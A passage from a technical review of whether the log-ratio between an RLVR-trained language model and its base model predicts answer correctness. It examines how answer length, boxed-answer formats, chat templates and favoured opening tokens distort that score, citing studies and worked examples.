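The main gains over the trained model, 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points, come from the best of ten settings on the same 30 problems. On average, only DAPO beat its trained model. Sampling noise alone gives each accuracy a standard error of up to 1.6 points. But extrapolation beats ordinary replacement fairly consistently. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* reports a similar pattern on Minerva, a set of 272 undergraduate science problems, where the best settings gained 0.8 to 2.0 points over replacement.

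In the second version, the trained DAPO model wrote the text itself. Accuracy rose from 52.5 per cent to 54.0 with 1.8 per cent of tokens redrawn, to 55.3 with 5.2 per cent and to 55.1 with 20 per cent. The formula may account for little of this gain, because rejecting a token and drawing again already changes the odds. The trained model writes "So" 20 per cent of the time. Redrawing every "So" once from the same model would reduce that to 4 per cent, and extrapolation would lower it only slightly further, to 3.3. A run that redrew from the ordinary trained model would separate the two effects. Both effects favour tokens that training made more likely, so the result still suggests that favouring tokens with a higher log-ratio improves accuracy.

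Extrapolation also comes closer than replacement to testing the score. Suppose one applied it at every position with a tiny γ. Differentiating the expected mark shows how fast accuracy on a problem would change:

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{d\gamma}\bigg|_{\gamma=0} = \mathrm{Cov}\Big(R,\ \sum_t (\ell_t - \mathrm{KL}_t)\Big)$$

Here *R* is the mark, KL*ₜ* is the divergence of the trained model from the base model at position *t*, and the covariance is over the trained model's answers to that problem. Accuracy would rise only if right answers tended to have higher log-ratios than wrong ones, after subtracting the average log-ratio at each position. The DAPO result is therefore evidence that some version of the score is related to correctness, but it is weak evidence, because the actual method redrew selected tokens and a positive covariance is compatible with an AUROC barely above 0.5.

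Huang and colleagues also prove that some positive γ raises the expected reward. Their proof assumes idealised updates that multiply each answer's probability by an exponential of its advantage, and such updates would already make the log-ratio rank right answers above wrong ones. They acknowledge that real training, which leaves most tokens nearly unchanged, differs from these updates.

### Why most tokens hardly change

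Huang and colleagues explain the sparsity by the size of the updates. A language model computes its next-token probabilities from a list of raw scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. For a token with probability π that clipping does not affect, the total size of the gradient on these scores is

$$2\,|w|\,(1-\pi)$$

where *w* is the answer's advantage times the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at sampling. A token with probability 0.02 gets 49 times the gradient of a token with probability 0.98 if *w* is the same. In one step of DAPO training, 59.5 per cent of sampled tokens had a probability of at least 0.98 and only 3.2 per cent had one below 0.02. If *w* is similar across both groups, the small group still contributes at least 2.6 times as much gradient as the large one.

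The formula gives the size of a token's update but not its direction, so a rare token in a wrong answer gets a large downward update even if it was a good choice.

Huang and colleagues show that the tokens with the highest log-ratios have low probabilities under both models. This is partly arithmetic, because a token with a base-model probability of 0.9 cannot have a log-ratio above 0.11, while one with a probability of 0.1 can reach 2.3.

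DAPO training mostly reordered tokens that were already plausible under the base model. Their base-model probabilities may have been low, but they were rarely negligible. Meng and colleagues found that, at positions where DAPO had changed the model substantially, the trained model's most probable token was among the base model's top three more than 80 per cent of the time. The base model had given that token a probability below 0.01 only about 5 per cent of the time.

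To test whether training needs the less likely tokens, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO and used top-*p* sampling to generate its practice answers. This method draws only from the most probable tokens, taking just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to *p*. Even a *p* of 0.95 reduced the final accuracy on AIME 2024 substantially, and 0.9 and 0.7 reduced it further. So training needs those tokens in its practice answers, though the filter may also have lowered accuracy by making the answers in a group more alike, which probably leaves fewer groups with both right and wrong answers to learn from. The experiment also doesn't show that the tokens it excluded are the ones a finished model's log-ratio would mark.

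Accuracy gains from changing the weight of different tokens during training are poor evidence about which tokens matter, because opposite weightings can both help. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Huang and colleagues increased the advantage of low-probability tokens, and average accuracy over three contests rose from 42.1 to 43.8 per cent. A rival method that favours high-probability tokens reached 43.1, although it used a different clipping limit. Meng and colleagues also weighted tokens by how much the latest update had changed the model at each one. Favouring the most changed tokens gave 45.1 per cent and favouring the least changed gave 44.9, compared with 42.5 for ordinary DAPO.

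### When the answer does not depend on the reasoning

All these experiments use competition mathematics, where the working clearly affects the answer, which isn't true of every task with a verifier. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically marked puzzles and exercises.

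Their first measure, the causal importance of reasoning, cuts the model's reasoning short after each token and has it answer immediately. If the probability of its original answer hardly changes, the rest of the reasoning was not needed for that answer. The second measure, the sufficiency of reasoning, removes any explicit statement of the answer from the reasoning, then checks whether GPT-4o-mini reaches the same answer from the reasoning alone as it does from the reasoning and the question together.

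Causal importance fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer directly, without reasoning. Compared with this direct-answer model, the model trained to reason was on average 5 percentage points less accurate on tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, and 18 points more accurate on the other tasks.

This is compatible with the swapping experiments, because the ReasoningGym model is about a tenth the size of the 32-billion-parameter models, and causal importance rose on some of the mathematical tasks, including geometry. But it limits how far the AIME results apply. If a model's answer is in effect fixed before it starts to reason, most of its tokens have little influence on whether that answer is right. The sequence log-ratio still includes the log-ratios of those tokens, which could easily outweigh those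 of the few tokens that state the answer.

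## How answer length distorts the score

Summing the log-ratios of all tokens also makes the score depend on the answer's length. Yang and colleagues show this in a short appendix, which is probably the most direct published test of the sequence log-ratio on mathematics. They sampled 32 answers to one AIME 2024 problem from Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, a smaller relative of the ORZ model above, and used its starting checkpoint, Qwen2.5-7B-Base, as the reference policy. They plotted the running sum of token log-ratios along each answer, colouring right and wrong answers differently.

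The running sum of the log-ratio rose with length in all 32 answers, and longer answers tended to end higher. Because wrong answers are usually longer than right ones, Yang and colleagues conclude that the log-ratio does not reliably predict correctness, and they train a different score instead. But they tested only one problem. They also report no AUROC and no result for the mean log-ratio, although they could have computed both from the same 32 answers.

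Their conclusion relies on wrong answers being longer, and the evidence for that is much broader. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, sampled 20 answers per problem from four reasoning models. They then compared keeping the answer with the shortest reasoning, a random answer, or the answer with the longest reasoning. The table gives the percentage accuracy for each choice, averaged over three mathematics contests of 30 problems each.

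| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4 | 47.7 | 28.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1 | 68.9 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.3 | 78.2 | 58.9 |

If the sequence log-ratio always ranked the longest answer first, best-of-20 selection would have the accuracy shown in the last column, which is 12 to 19 percentage points lower than picking at random. The real score presumably follows length less closely, so it should lower accuracy less. Hassid and colleagues left out answers that ran past the limit of 32,768 tokens, so unfinished answers don't explain the pattern.

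The longest answer was right less often than a randomly chosen one in every contest for every model. The shortest answer's advantage over a random one was less consistent. On AIME 2025, for example, QwQ-32B's shortest answers were right 66.7 per cent of the time, compared with 72.3 per cent for randomly chosen ones.

### Why the sum grows

On text the reasoning model generates, the average log-ratio at each position is the KL divergence between the two models. This is never negative, so the sum tends to grow as the answer gets longer. How much a token adds on average depends on how much the models differ at that position, which may be unrelated to whether the solution is going well.

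In an invented example, a right answer has 1,000 tokens with an average log-ratio of 0.022, for a total of 22. A wrong answer has 3,000 tokens with an average of 0.018, for a total of 54. Ranking by total puts the wrong answer first, and ranking by average corrects this.

On text sampled from the base model, the average log-ratio per token is negative instead, so longer answers tend to have lower totals. This favours right answers, which tend to be shorter. If a right answer of 1,000 tokens and a wrong one of 3,000 both average −0.02, their totals are −20 and −60, and the right answer scores higher only because it is shorter. A high AUROC on the base model's answers could therefore be as misleading as a low one on the reasoning model's answers.

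At the theoretical optimum, all right answers to a problem have the same log-ratio, so answer length shouldn't distort the score. If the base model solves the problem with probability *p*, training can multiply the probability of every right answer by at most 1/*p*, because those probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Their log-ratio is therefore at most −log *p*. For a problem that the base model solves 1 per cent of the time, the limit is 4.6, however long the answer. A total of 54 would require a problem that the base model solves about once in 3 × 10²³ attempts, and a wrong answer shouldn't have a positive total. A very large total is therefore a sign that most of the log-ratio comes from something other than a uniform reward for correctness.

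### Length in preference-trained chat models

Researchers found a similar effect in chat models before they applied the log-ratio to RLVR. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on human preferences between summaries and between chat responses, then tested how well a linear function of answer length predicted the implicit reward.

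Length had little or no relation to the reward on answers from the preference data, but it explained 30 to 46 per cent of the reward's variance on answers written by the trained model (a correlation of about 0.55 to 0.68). Park and colleagues attribute this to the unfamiliarity of the trained model's answers. Without a length correction, these were about twice as long on average as those in the data, so the implicit reward had to extrapolate.

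The link to KL divergence suggests a simpler explanation for at least part of the result. The summed log-ratio should tend to rise on the trained model's own answers in particular, whether or not the reward extrapolates badly. Repeating the analysis with the mean log-ratio would have helped separate the two explanations.

Park and colleagues also found that a model's average answer length was only weakly related to its total KL divergence from the reference policy. This is consistent with the explanation because the comparison is between different models, and a model that writes short answers can still have a large total divergence if it differs more from the reference at each token.

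### Dividing by the number of tokens

The mean log-ratio removes the growth that comes purely from adding more terms. At the exact optimum, right answers have positive totals and wrong ones have negative totals. Dividing by length doesn't change the sign, so the mean still separates them. Oh and colleagues often averaged their agent scores over tokens or steps, which also avoided much of this growth.

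The mean can still depend on length if the typical log-ratio changes during an answer. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) finds that tokens near the end of a response have higher log-probabilities than those near the beginning, so longer responses have a higher average log-probability. These are log-probabilities under a single model, and the log-ratio between two models could behave differently. But if both models assign higher probabilities to later tokens, the positive log-ratios must shrink, because a token that is already likely under the base model can't become much more likely under the reasoning model.

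Suppose log-ratios average 0.03 over the first 500 tokens and 0.01 after that, in both right and wrong answers. The mean is then 0.020 for a 1,000-token answer and 0.013 for a 3,000-token answer. Shorter answers therefore have higher means, and they are also more often right, so the mean would seem to predict correctness even though the log-ratios at any given position carry no information about it.

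Averages over short answers are also noisier. In the example with 22 and 54, suppose individual log-ratios vary independently around their averages with a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error of the mean is then 0.0095 for the short answer and 0.0055 for the long one, both larger than the 0.004 gap between the two averages. The right answer would have the higher average only about 64 per cent of the time. In a large sample, the highest and lowest averages would tend to belong to short answers. Best-of-N keeps only the answer with the highest average, so it would pick short answers more often than their quality justifies.

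### Subtracting a length penalty

Another remedy keeps the sum but charges a fixed amount α for each token:

$$L_{\alpha}(y) = L(y) - \alpha T$$

The next table applies two values of α to the earlier example, with a short wrong answer added.

| Answer | Tokens | Mean | Sum | Score with α = 0.02 | Score with α = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,000 | 0.022 | 22 | 2 | −8 |
| Wrong, long | 3,000 | 0.018 | 54 | −6 | −36 |
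| Wrong, short | 500 | 0.016 | 8 | −2 | −7 |

The right answer ranks first for any α between 0.016 and 0.028. A smaller α puts the long wrong answer first, and a larger α puts the short wrong answer first.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, choose α without an answer key. They sample several answers to each prompt from a preference-trained chat model and treat the highest-scoring one as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser. They then search for the α that makes winners and losers equally long on average. With no penalty, the winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. With an α of 0.023 per character, they were 21 characters shorter.

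Equal length is a sensible target for chat, where the preference dataset used as a standard had almost no length difference between preferred and rejected answers, but it is the wrong target for mathematics. *ShorterBetter* (2025) compared right and wrong answers to the same problems from two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its answers). The wrong answers were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other. A perfect verifier would therefore choose winners much shorter than the losers, so forcing the lengths to match would leave some of the summing effect in place.

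If the length penalty is too strong, the score does little more than pick the shortest answer. In Hassid and colleagues' experiment, picking the shortest answer beat random choice by 2 to 16 percentage points. A penalised log-ratio could achieve the same gain without using any information from the two models' probabilities, so tests of it should also report the accuracy of picking the shortest answer.

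### Regression on length

Regressing the score on length gives an estimate of the length effect, which can be subtracted from each score before ranking the answers. Fitting one line to all problems can misestimate this effect, because harder problems need longer answers and the unknown constant in the log-ratio also varies with difficulty. The slope then partly reflects differences between problems, when choosing an answer depends only on differences between answers to the same problem.

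Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found this kind of failure in ordinary reward models when they tested a published correction that fits a smooth curve of reward against length. Across five reward models on AlpacaEval, a set of chat instructions, the average absolute pooled correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But within prompts, the correlation was negative after the correction for the four strongest reward models, and for three of them it was stronger than before. On GSM8K, the correlation within problems ended up positive for all five models, and best-of-N accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points for one of them.

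Fitting a separate line within each problem avoids the mixing but removes some real information. If wrong answers tend to be longer, length predicts correctness, and the regression removes that part of the score's predictive power. The AUROC of the remainder shows whether the log-ratio predicts anything beyond what length does, not how well the original score predicts correctness.

Training a model on a length-corrected score can also replace the length bias with another problem, an effect Lamparth and colleagues call bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a learned reward model and a penalty for each token. The strongest penalty cut the average response from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56 to 41 per cent, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Runs without the penalty showed neither change.

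They also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases and found that none came with enough evidence to rule out such a shift. For five of the methods, including Park and colleagues' length penalty, true quality fell in at least one setting. Ranking finished answers puts less optimization pressure on a score than training does, but the result is a reason to check which answers a corrected log-ratio selects, as well as its correlation with length.

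### Comparing answers of similar length

A cleaner test compares right and wrong answers to the same problem that have nearly the same length. This avoids assuming that length has a linear effect. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) finds that the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss rises and then falls as their reasoning gets longer. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that very short answers often lack the reasoning they need. A fixed penalty per token would also move those answers up the ranking.

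Matching right and wrong answers by length discards much of the data. If the right answers to a problem have 4,000 to 7,000 tokens and the wrong ones 6,000 to 15,000, only those between 6,000 and 7,000 can be compared. The right answers in that range are unusually long and the wrong ones unusually short, so the result may not apply to typical answers. With 32 answers per problem, there may be only a few usable pairs, so the test would need many problems. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for the log-ratio between an RLVR-trained model and its base.

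### Length preferences from GRPO's averaging

Length can also enter the log-ratio because training changed how long the model's answers are. The original form of GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each answer before averaging over the group. Every token's share of the update is therefore the answer's advantage divided by its length:

$$w_{i,t} = \frac{A_i}{T_i}$$

In the earlier group of eight answers, two of which were right, each right answer had an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one had −0.58. These advantages give the following push on each token:

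| Answer | Push per token at 1,000 tokens | Push per token at 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.00173 | +0.00058 |
| Wrong | −0.00058 | −0.00019 |

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that dividing by length favours short answers among the right ones and long answers among the wrong ones. This bias could explain part of the growth in answer length that developers often interpret as a sign of better reasoning. It isn't specific to GRPO, because the popular open-source PPO implementations they examined also divide by length, although PPO's formal objective does not.

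This also affects the choice between the sum and the mean. If each token's log-probability changes roughly in proportion to its push, the sum over a right answer changes by the same amount whatever its length, while the mean changes less for a longer one. Liu and colleagues propose a version called Dr. GRPO, which removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation. Under Dr. GRPO, the mean would change by the same amount at every length, and the sum would change more for longer answers. Real updates won't follow this pattern exactly, because all tokens share the same model weights. Still, whether the sum or the mean corrects better for length may depend on whether the training code divides by length, which an outsider can't determine from the two checkpoints.

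Researchers disagree about how large the bias is in practice. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) finds that a model trained on both right and wrong answers writes longer outputs than one trained only on right answers, which fits Liu and colleagues' account. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is small in GRPO because right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update. It predicts a larger effect in GSPO, a variant that clips whole answers instead of single tokens, where right answers dominate the updates and responses become shorter.

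A small comparison in *R²PO* (2026) suggests that most of the length gap can exist before reinforcement learning. On the first 100 test problems of GSM8K, the base model's right answers averaged 212 tokens and its wrong ones 281. After 100 steps of GRPO, the averages were 212 and 295. The 14-token increase for wrong answers is small, but in the direction that Liu and colleagues predict. It might also arise because the trained model solves the easier problems, so that its remaining failures are on harder ones with longer answers.

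### Explicit rewards for shorter answers

Some developers reward brevity deliberately. *DAPO* penalises only very long answers, whereas a method described in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) adjusts the reward of every right answer:

$$R = 1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{T - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)$$

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the lengths of right answers to the same problem, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Wrong answers get 0. When α is 0.4, a right answer of average length gets 0.80, one a standard deviation shorter gets 0.89, and one a standard deviation longer gets 0.71. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) uses a similar reward only on easy problems, and reports much shorter answers with almost the same performance.

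At the KL-penalised optimum, the log-ratio would reproduce these differences. With β at 0.5, the shorter of those two right answers would have a log-ratio 0.37 higher than the longer one's. Right answers would still rank above wrong ones, because their reward stays above zero as long as α is at most 1.

A penalty that grows in proportion to length has no such limit, and could push a long right answer below a short wrong one. Park and colleagues derive the identity for this case, where training maximises the reward minus α for each token:

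$$R(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) + \alpha T$$

When training penalizes length, the implicit reward already includes that penalty, so recovering the reward for correctness means adding α*T* back. Correcting for drift in the summed log-ratio means subtracting an amount that grows with length. A model trained with a length penalty can need both corrections, which partly cancel. Applying only the usual subtraction would penalize long correct answers twice.

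## How format and style distort the score

Two answers of the same length can still have very different log-ratios if they differ in wording. Reinforcement learning changes how a model presents its answers as well as how often they are right. It can teach the model to put the final answer in a box, to open with a particular word or to write its working as Python. Earlier supervised tuning usually adds other features, such as tags around the model's thinking, the markers of a chat template (the fixed text that separates the user's turn from the model's) and an assistant's tone. The log-ratio reflects all these changes along with any change in the reasoning.

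Suppose the problem is to find the area of a triangle with base 6 and height 5. Two answers have the same correct working, but one puts 15 in a box and the other ends with "so the area is 15". The base model gives the boxed ending a probability of 0.05 and the plain one 0.60. Training raises the boxed ending to 0.90 and lowers the plain one to 0.05. A third answer doesn't halve the product and puts 30 in a box.

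| Part of the answer | Right, boxed | Right, in words | Wrong, boxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | +0.80 | +0.80 | −1.20 |
| Ending | +2.89 | −2.48 | +2.89 |
| Sequence log-ratio | 3.69 | −1.68 | 1.69 |

The scores of the boxed and unboxed endings differ by about 5.4, while those of right and wrong working differ by only 2. The wrong answer with a box therefore ranks above the right answer without one.

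If all three answers had a box, the ending would add the same amount to each summed log-ratio, and the sums would rank the answers by their working. Length would still distort the mean log-ratio, which divides that amount by the number of tokens in the answer. An ending that adds 2.89 to the sum adds 0.029 to the mean of a 100-token answer and 0.003 to that of a 1,000-token answer.

### Answer boxes and the programs that read them

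Some verifiers check only for a boxed answer, so a correct answer without a box gets 0. At the theoretical optimum, the log-ratio would reproduce the verifier's marks exactly, so that correct answer would have the same log-ratio as a wrong one.

In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured this change of habit in six released pairs in which reinforcement learning had started directly from the base model. The test used multiple-choice questions outside the mathematics that training had rewarded. Among outputs with a readable answer, 26.6 per cent of the base models' contained a box, compared with 58.3 per cent of the trained models'. The base models mostly stated their answers in a sentence. For four of the pairs, all with 7-billion-parameter models, scoring with graders copied from public code showed large gains from training. Most of these graders checked the box first. When Lyu used one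 grader that reads an answer in either place, 82 per cent of the gain disappeared.

A grader that reads only boxed answers can also make the log-ratio look better than it is. Suppose 58.3 per cent of a model's answers are boxed, and 60 per cent are right in both the boxed and unboxed groups. A score that only detects boxes has an AUROC of 0.5 against the true labels, but 0.82 against that grader's labels, because the grader marks every unboxed answer wrong. A test of the log-ratio therefore needs a grader whose labels don't depend on the answer's format.

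The box may matter much less on benchmarks such as MATH-500 and GSM8K, where most people would test the log-ratio. Lyu found a box in 96 to 97 per cent of readable outputs on those two benchmarks, from both the base and the trained models. The effect also varies between pairs of models. For Qwen2.5-32B and its DAPO-trained version, format accounted for only 2.1 per cent of the reported gain on questions outside mathematics (95 per cent interval −18.5 to 19.9 per cent). That base model already boxed nearly every answer when the prompt asked for it.

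Training can change other features of layout more. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) trained a model to find the longest increasing subsequence of a list of numbers, once with a reward for the answer alone and once with an added reward for format. Both versions reached similar accuracy, but with the format reward, nearly all responses contained Python code, compared with 35.1 per cent for the base model. The log-ratio from that run would be much higher for code, even though the model didn't work through the code to get its answers.

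### Templates and end markers

A chat model ends its answer with a special marker. A base model that has never seen the marker might give it a probability of one in a million, while the trained model gives it 0.99, so that token has a log-ratio of 13.8. When the score is a sum, every finished answer to a problem gets about the same bonus, which mostly cancels when those answers are compared. An answer cut off by the length limit has no marker and gets no bonus. Since unfinished answers are usually wrong, the score would seem to predict correctness even if it only reflected whether the model finished.

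Differences in prompt format can also distort the log-ratio. In one pair that Lyu examined, Qwen2.5-1.5B and its Open-Reasoner-Zero version, the trained model came with a different chat template from its base. If each model uses its own template, the log-ratio reflects differences between the prompts as well as the models. If both use the same template, it may be unfamiliar to one of them.

The prompt's wording also affects the score. Asking for a box makes the base model more likely to write one, which shrinks the box's log-ratio. But in Lyu's four pairs, format still accounted for 79 per cent of the reported gain when the prompt asked for a box, compared with 86 per cent when it did not.

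### Favoured openings

The first word of a solution is often a formality such as "First" or "Let". Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, tested how much the first token affects accuracy. They made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct begin its GSM8K answers with each of its 20 most probable first tokens, then let it continue normally. The most probable token had an average probability of 0.653 and the twentieth 0.000013, a ratio of about 50,000. Accuracy was 87.69 per cent with the most probable token and 85.41 per cent with the twentieth.

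At the KL-penalised optimum, the log-ratios of the two openings should differ by less than 0.03 for a problem with exactly these two success rates, whatever the value of β. Real training can move them much further apart. GRPO gives the opening the same advantage as the tokens that solve the problem, and the most common opening appears in the largest number of successful answers. Kim and No found that its probability rose steadily during training. If it rose from 0.653 to 0.95, its log-ratio would be +0.37, while the log-ratio for all other openings combined would be −1.94.

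Training can also make a rare opening the most common one, and which opening it favours depends on the verifier. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately with two verifiers. One checked the final answers to problems from the MATH dataset. The other checked whether a response followed explicit instructions, such as starting every sentence with a given word. They then compared the base and trained models' next-token probabilities on the same responses, all written by the base model. The prompts came from AIME and two tests of instruction following, IFEval and IFBench.

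In all twelve combinations of model, verifier and test, the two models differed most at the first token. On AIME, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence at the first token was 9.8 to 106.7 times the average in the main body of the answer. Wei and colleagues also found that, at the tenth of positions with the highest divergence, the trained model's top choice was among the base model's top three 89.3 to 99.4 per cent of the time. On AIME, the base model gave that choice an average probability of 55 to 71 per cent. A token to which the base model gives a probability of 55 per cent can't have a log-ratio above 0.60.

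The first token on AIME was an exception. The table shows how the base model rated the trained model's top token. The last column gives the highest possible log-ratio for a token with the average base-model probability.

| Base model | Verifier | Median rank in base model | Average base probability | Maximum log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Mathematics | 6 | 4.5% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Instructions | 14.5 | 1.9% | 4.0 |
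| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | 1 | 39.4% | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instructions | 18 | 0.4% | 5.5 |

Two training runs started from the same base model. The top choice for the opening word was "Alright" or "To" after training on mathematics, which leads into step-by-step working, and "Answer" after training on instructions, which leads straight to a result. The log-ratios from the two runs would therefore favour different openings to the same mathematics problem.

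This preference can also affect whether a model solves a problem. When Wei and colleagues forced the instruction-trained models to open as the base model would, or with step-by-step wording, the models solved more problems at least once in 32 attempts, in both model families and on both AIME and a subset of MATH-500. In the reverse test, forcing a direct-answer opening hurt Qwen3-8B-Base but had a neutral or positive effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Each training run used only one random seed.

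Kim and No's flat accuracy is compatible with these results if most of their openings led to the same kind of step-by-step solution. The log-ratio of an opening may then help predict correctness when the opening decides whether the model works step by step, but very little when the choice is between "First" and "Let". The opening's weight in the score also depends on the length of the answer. For Qwen3-8B-Base after mathematics training, the first token diverged about 19 times as much as the average token in the body of the answer. That is a small share of the total divergence in a solution with thousands of tokens but a large share in a 50-token answer.

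Style words later in an answer can have large log-ratios too. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) compared a student, Qwen3-1.7B, with a teacher, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, on 8,192 responses. The average absolute log-ratio was 1.226 for style tokens and 0.347 for mathematical tokens. But there were about 4.7 million mathematical tokens and only 0.6 million style tokens, so the mathematical tokens still contributed roughly twice as much to the total absolute log-ratio. The teacher and student are different models, so the proportions could differ for a model and its own earlier checkpoint.

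### Ratios trained on human preferences

The most direct evidence that a log-ratio can depend on surface wording comes from models trained on preferences. Their training directly fits the log-ratio to rank preferred answers above rejected ones. RLVR does not train the log-ratio to rank answers, so applying these results to RLVR is an inference.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares such ratios with ordinary reward models, which add a linear layer that turns a language model's internal representation of an answer into a score. The tests used three chat models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On data like the training data, the ordinary reward model did better in 52 per cent of the comparisons. On other datasets it did better in more than 90 per cent, and the ratio's accuracy was lower by 3 per cent on average and 7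 per cent at most. In another test, with the 2-billion-parameter model, the ratio also did worse when the prompts stayed the same and only the model writing the responses changed.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated the cause in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* by training both kinds of score from the same language models, with the same data and loss. In a controlled test, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and both scores were trained to rank four handwritten responses expressing agreement above four expressing disagreement. Both learned to do this perfectly. On paraphrases of the responses, the linear-layer model was still right every time, but the ratio was right only about 2 per cent of the time. Random guessing would be right half the time, so the ratio was systematically ranking the paraphrases backwards.

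In a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained six chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on either UltraFeedback (general chat preferences) or RewardMATH (right and wrong mathematical solutions). The table gives the share of pairs in which the better answer scored higher. "New wording" means paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish for the models trained on UltraFeedback, and the mathematics part of RewardBench, another benchmark, for those trained on RewardMATH.

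| Training data | Test | Linear layer | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Similar data | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| UltraFeedback | New wording | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| RewardMATH | Similar data | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| RewardMATH | New wording | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

The fifth row is the most worrying for a test of mathematical correctness, because a ratio that ranked held-out solutions almost perfectly did little better than chance on solutions from another collection. The third row is a reason not to dismiss the ratio, since the ratio trained on chat did better on mathematics and code than the linear-layer model.

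Razin and colleagues explain the sensitivity to wording by examining a single training update. When the linear-layer model learns to prefer one answer, the scores of other answers change according to how similar their internal representations are to that answer's. A paraphrase usually has a similar representation, so its score rises too. The ratio instead depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. These must sum to 1, so raising the probability of one word can lower the probabilities of its synonyms.

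Suppose a model can reply with one of four tokens, and training raises the raw score of "Yes" by 1 and lowers that of "No" by 1.

| Token | Probability before | Probability after | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.40 | 0.70 | +0.55 |
| Sure | 0.30 | 0.19 | −0.45 |
| No | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.45 |
| Never | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.45 |

The ratio now ranks "Yes" above "No", but it gives "Sure" and "Never" the same score. Razin and colleagues prove this in general for one-token answers and fixed internal representations, where the ratio's accuracy on tokens absent from training stays at 0.5. With longer answers, competition between tokens can make the ratio rank a paraphrase of a good answer below a paraphrase of a bad one. Their experiments, in which they trained all the weights on full-length answers, show that this sensitivity to wording doesn't depend on the proof's simplifications.

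They also reject a popular explanation, that the ratio does worse because its model must learn to write good answers, which is harder than recognising them. The ratio can separate right answers from wrong ones as long as the probability of right answers rises by a fixed factor, even if they remain almost impossible to generate. They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. A ratio based on Pythia-1B, a small language model, identified valid routes in 99.3 per cent of test pairs, against 98.0 per cent for the linear-layer model, although Pythia-1B itself generated no valid routes.

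Tokens also compete for probability in RLVR, because the model's probabilities still have to sum to 1. However, RLVR trains on many answers that the model samples itself, so a successful method probably appears in several wordings. That should make the log-ratio depend less on exact wording than it does for a model trained on four fixed responses. The size of this difference is unknown, and the paraphrase tests above can't be used to measure it.

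### Which habits each reference policy removes

The reference policy determines which of these habits affect the score. If the reference is the base model, as in the Sokoban experiment, the ratio includes the effects of tuning done before reinforcement learning. Thinking tags, end markers and an assistant's tone can then have high log-ratios even if reinforcement learning never changed them. If the reference is instead the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning, both models already use these conventions, so most of their effect cancels.

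Kim and No report that on GSM8K, the base version of Gemma4-31B spreads its first-token probability fairly widely, while the instruction-tuned version puts nearly all of it on one token. They note that comparing this released pair can't show whether RLVR caused the change, because the two versions differ by all of post-training.

Even when the reference is the exact starting checkpoint, the log-ratio still reflects habits learned during reinforcement learning. Lyu's pairs used that checkpoint as the base model, and answers still moved into boxes. Reinforcement learning that starts from a base model has to teach any format the verifier requires, so the log-ratio may contain more formatting than it would if supervised tuning had taught the format first. One possible remedy is a reference trained from the same base with a reward for format alone. The ratio would then cancel the formatting both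 runs learned, though the runs could also acquire different quirks.

### Controls for wording

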